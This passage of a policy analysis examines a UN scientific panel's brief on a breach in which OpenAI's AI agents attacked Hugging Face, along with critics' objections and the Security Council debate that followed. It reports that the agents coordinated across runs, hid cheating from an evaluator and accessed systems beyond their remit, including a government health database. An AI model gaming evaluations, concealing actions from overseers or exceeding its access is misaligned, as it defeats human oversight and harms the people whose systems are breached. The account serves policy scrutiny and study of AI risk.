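Qinghua Lu, a panel member from Australia, pointed to industries that have learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. The panel reviews such practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, but makes no recommendations. Here too, the distinction between offering options and making recommendations is slight. "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones," Lu says in the press release, and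 UN News reported that the panel had called for this.

### What the panel declined to predict

In its press release, the panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. On a strict reading, OpenAI had already lost control, because according to the OECD's entry it did not notice the breach for days and so could not have stopped it during that time. The panel is more worried about "severe" loss of control, which it treats as a possible future development.

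The brief gives no probability or date for that outcome. It notes that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It does not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. It argues that OpenAI and Hugging Face's success in stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

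80,000 Hours, writing about the same incidents, was less restrained and put a possible global catastrophe within the next one to ten years. The panel was right to avoid such a figure, because one breach with limited damage gives no basis for calculating it. But a brief that doesn't rank likelihoods is little help to a minister deciding how much to spend on the problem. The panel could have said how confident it was in each step of its argument, from the cause of the agents' behaviour to the claim that better agents will be harder to contain.

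### Why the version was "unedited"

UN offices use the label "advance unedited version" for documents they release before UN editors have finished editing them. The panel did not explain at length why it used the label, but its press release links publication to the Assembly's High-Level Week, when heads of state and government come to New York. A few more weeks of editing would have delayed publication until after those leaders had left.

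The haste shows in the press release, which prints one long sentence of Lu's twice in the same quotation. The label may also protect the panel, which had no formal procedure for correcting a published report and can now replace the text without announcing a correction. To its credit, the panel promised to post updated versions at the same web address and keep the earlier ones listed below. At the end of September the page still had only the 21 September version, and the panel's list of publications contained no other brief.

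### A change of plan

In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the instruments of AI governance as subjects for its briefs. It did not list loss of control, although the July report had covered it at some length.

The earlier report was closer to an early warning than the brief was. On 1 July the panel wrote that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions. The attack on Hugging Face began ten days later, though OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving out of public view since May. By September the story had been in the news for two months, and American legislators had already questioned the company. The brief came too late to alert anybody to the danger, but it could give governments without their own AI experts an account that did not come from OpenAI.

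Whether the panel chose the right subject depends on what the briefs are for. If they should cover the harms that affect the most people, child safety was the stronger choice, since the July report had already documented sexual deepfakes of more than a million children. The breach was the obvious choice if the briefs are meant for new developments that cannot wait for the next annual report. This second purpose is closer to what the panel announced in July, and to early warning. The drawback is that the panel's first two publications both give prominence to the subject its best-known member has campaigned on for years, which the International AI Safety Report, also led by him, covers every year.

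### Four objections

The most detailed criticism came on 6 October from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. All three had signed the July critique of the panel's independence. They object to the panel's choice and framing of the case, its treatment of liability and its lack of transparency.

Tucker and his co-authors ask why the panel began with this incident, and why it treats the breach as a problem of *agentic* AI. They see it as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. The panel concedes part of this, since the immediate lesson it draws is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But an ordinary security lapse does not explain why the agents coordinated between separate runs or hid their cheating from an evaluator. The incident was also a practical place to start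 because the panel is not allowed to do its own research, and disclosures from both companies and METR's review provided plenty of published evidence.

The critics argue that the system did not malfunction. They say OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, which left harmful shortcuts as the logical option. They accuse the panel of shifting the blame from the company to the model. Salvaggio had made a similar criticism of the July report's definition of AI.

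The panel anticipated this and states in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". But in one passage it attributes a motive to the agents, writing that they "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that anthropomorphic framing and science-fiction imagery could increase public fear and should not drive decisions.

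The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than the critics suggest. Most researchers call an agent misaligned if it takes a harmful shortcut because its training rewards the result. Tucker and his co-authors have a stronger case when they warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as a record of its intentions. But the concealment matters to a security team whatever its cause, because it makes the next breach harder to detect.

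**Liability.** The third complaint is that the panel looks for technical fixes when the law already offers a remedy, which is to make companies pay for the damage they cause. The panel does discuss civil liability, calling it "one established way" to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, and it considers how insurers could reward caution. It then lists difficulties, including proving causation, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm.

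Causation looks like a weak excuse here, because OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. The point about large losses is much stronger. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from a risk whose worst outcome would cost many times what the company is worth, and a lawsuit compensates nobody if the company cannot pay. Liability would suit breaches like the one at Hugging Face better than the disasters that worry Bengio. The panel could have drawn that distinction without prescribing anything.

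The brief cannot answer the objection that the panel is opaque. In July, Tucker and colleagues had already asked how the panel's independence was "understood, secured and demonstrated". The press release repeats the UN's assurances that its staff do not interfere, but those assurances do not cover the members' interests.

Those interests matter more in a brief about one company than in a general report. One panel member works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and others work for Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them influenced the text, but the panel did not name the drafters in its press release or say whether anyone had recused themselves. Ahmed published his report on the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic four days after the brief.

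### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after the brief appeared, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The brief did not cause the meeting, which France organised while holding the Council's presidency that month. The participation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had become public the week before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The Council had also discussed AI informally on 2 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. The Center's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions the brief as part of the week's backdrop, alongside breaches of government systems and calls to slow AI development.

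Bengio spoke first and named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. "The dangers are real and imminent," he told the Council, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). "Imminent" is a claim about timing, which the panel had declined to estimate two days earlier.

He also went beyond the panel's mandate, which excludes prescribing policy. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He called for licensing of the most advanced AI as well, according to Stanciuc. He is free to argue for all of this as a scientist, but in June he had told the Assembly that recommendations would quickly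 politicise the panel, and news reports of the Council meeting identified him as the panel's co-chair. When he addressed the Council a year earlier, before the panel had members, the UN listed him as a professor and the scientific director of LawZero.

The three company heads agreed with him on incident reporting. Altman wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did. An early-warning body would need this information, and the companies hold much of it. As Xinhua reports them, none of the proposals gives the panel a part in running such a system.

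The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed one such case, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The panel had published its assessment of OpenAI's agents two days earlier.

Governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the main positions. France wanted common rules within the UN and a global system of governance. Britain stressed transparency from companies and better protection against accidents. Russia said that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation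 reports. The Center notes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the two countries with the most advanced developers may exchange warnings without going through the panel.

### Did the panel cross the non-military line?

The Assembly limited the panel's activities to the non-military domain. The Security Council is responsible for international peace and security, and the meeting's theme was "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". A government that wanted to restrict the panel could question whether the co-chair should have attended.

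The best answer is that security covers more than military activity. The breach involved two private companies, and neither the agents nor their targets belonged to an army. France also based its case for involving the Council on civilian technology, arguing that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, including for people outside any government. The panel's July report had covered such dangers from criminals and terrorists. If Bengio was speaking only for himself, the limit did not apply to him.

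The panel nevertheless came closer to military matters in its press release, where it suggested that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". In UN usage, collective security means states acting together against threats to peace, which is the Security Council's responsibility. The phrase may help the panel get ministers' attention. But Russia, which insisted in June that the panel keep strictly to non-military matters, could quote it when the mandate is reviewed.

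### The call of 23 November

On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The call followed the panel's brief, but the brief did not necessarily prompt it. Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats days before the Assembly's session opened in September, and 128 of the 194 statements in that month's general debate mentioned AI, compared with only five statements four years earlier.

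Under its present terms, the panel could not provide the oversight Guterres asked for, because it has no right to inspect an AI system or demand information from a developer. Governments would have to create another body or rewrite resolution 79/325. His deadline falls in November 2027, six months after the panel presents its next annual report and during the Assembly session that will review the Compact. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to handle the negotiations.
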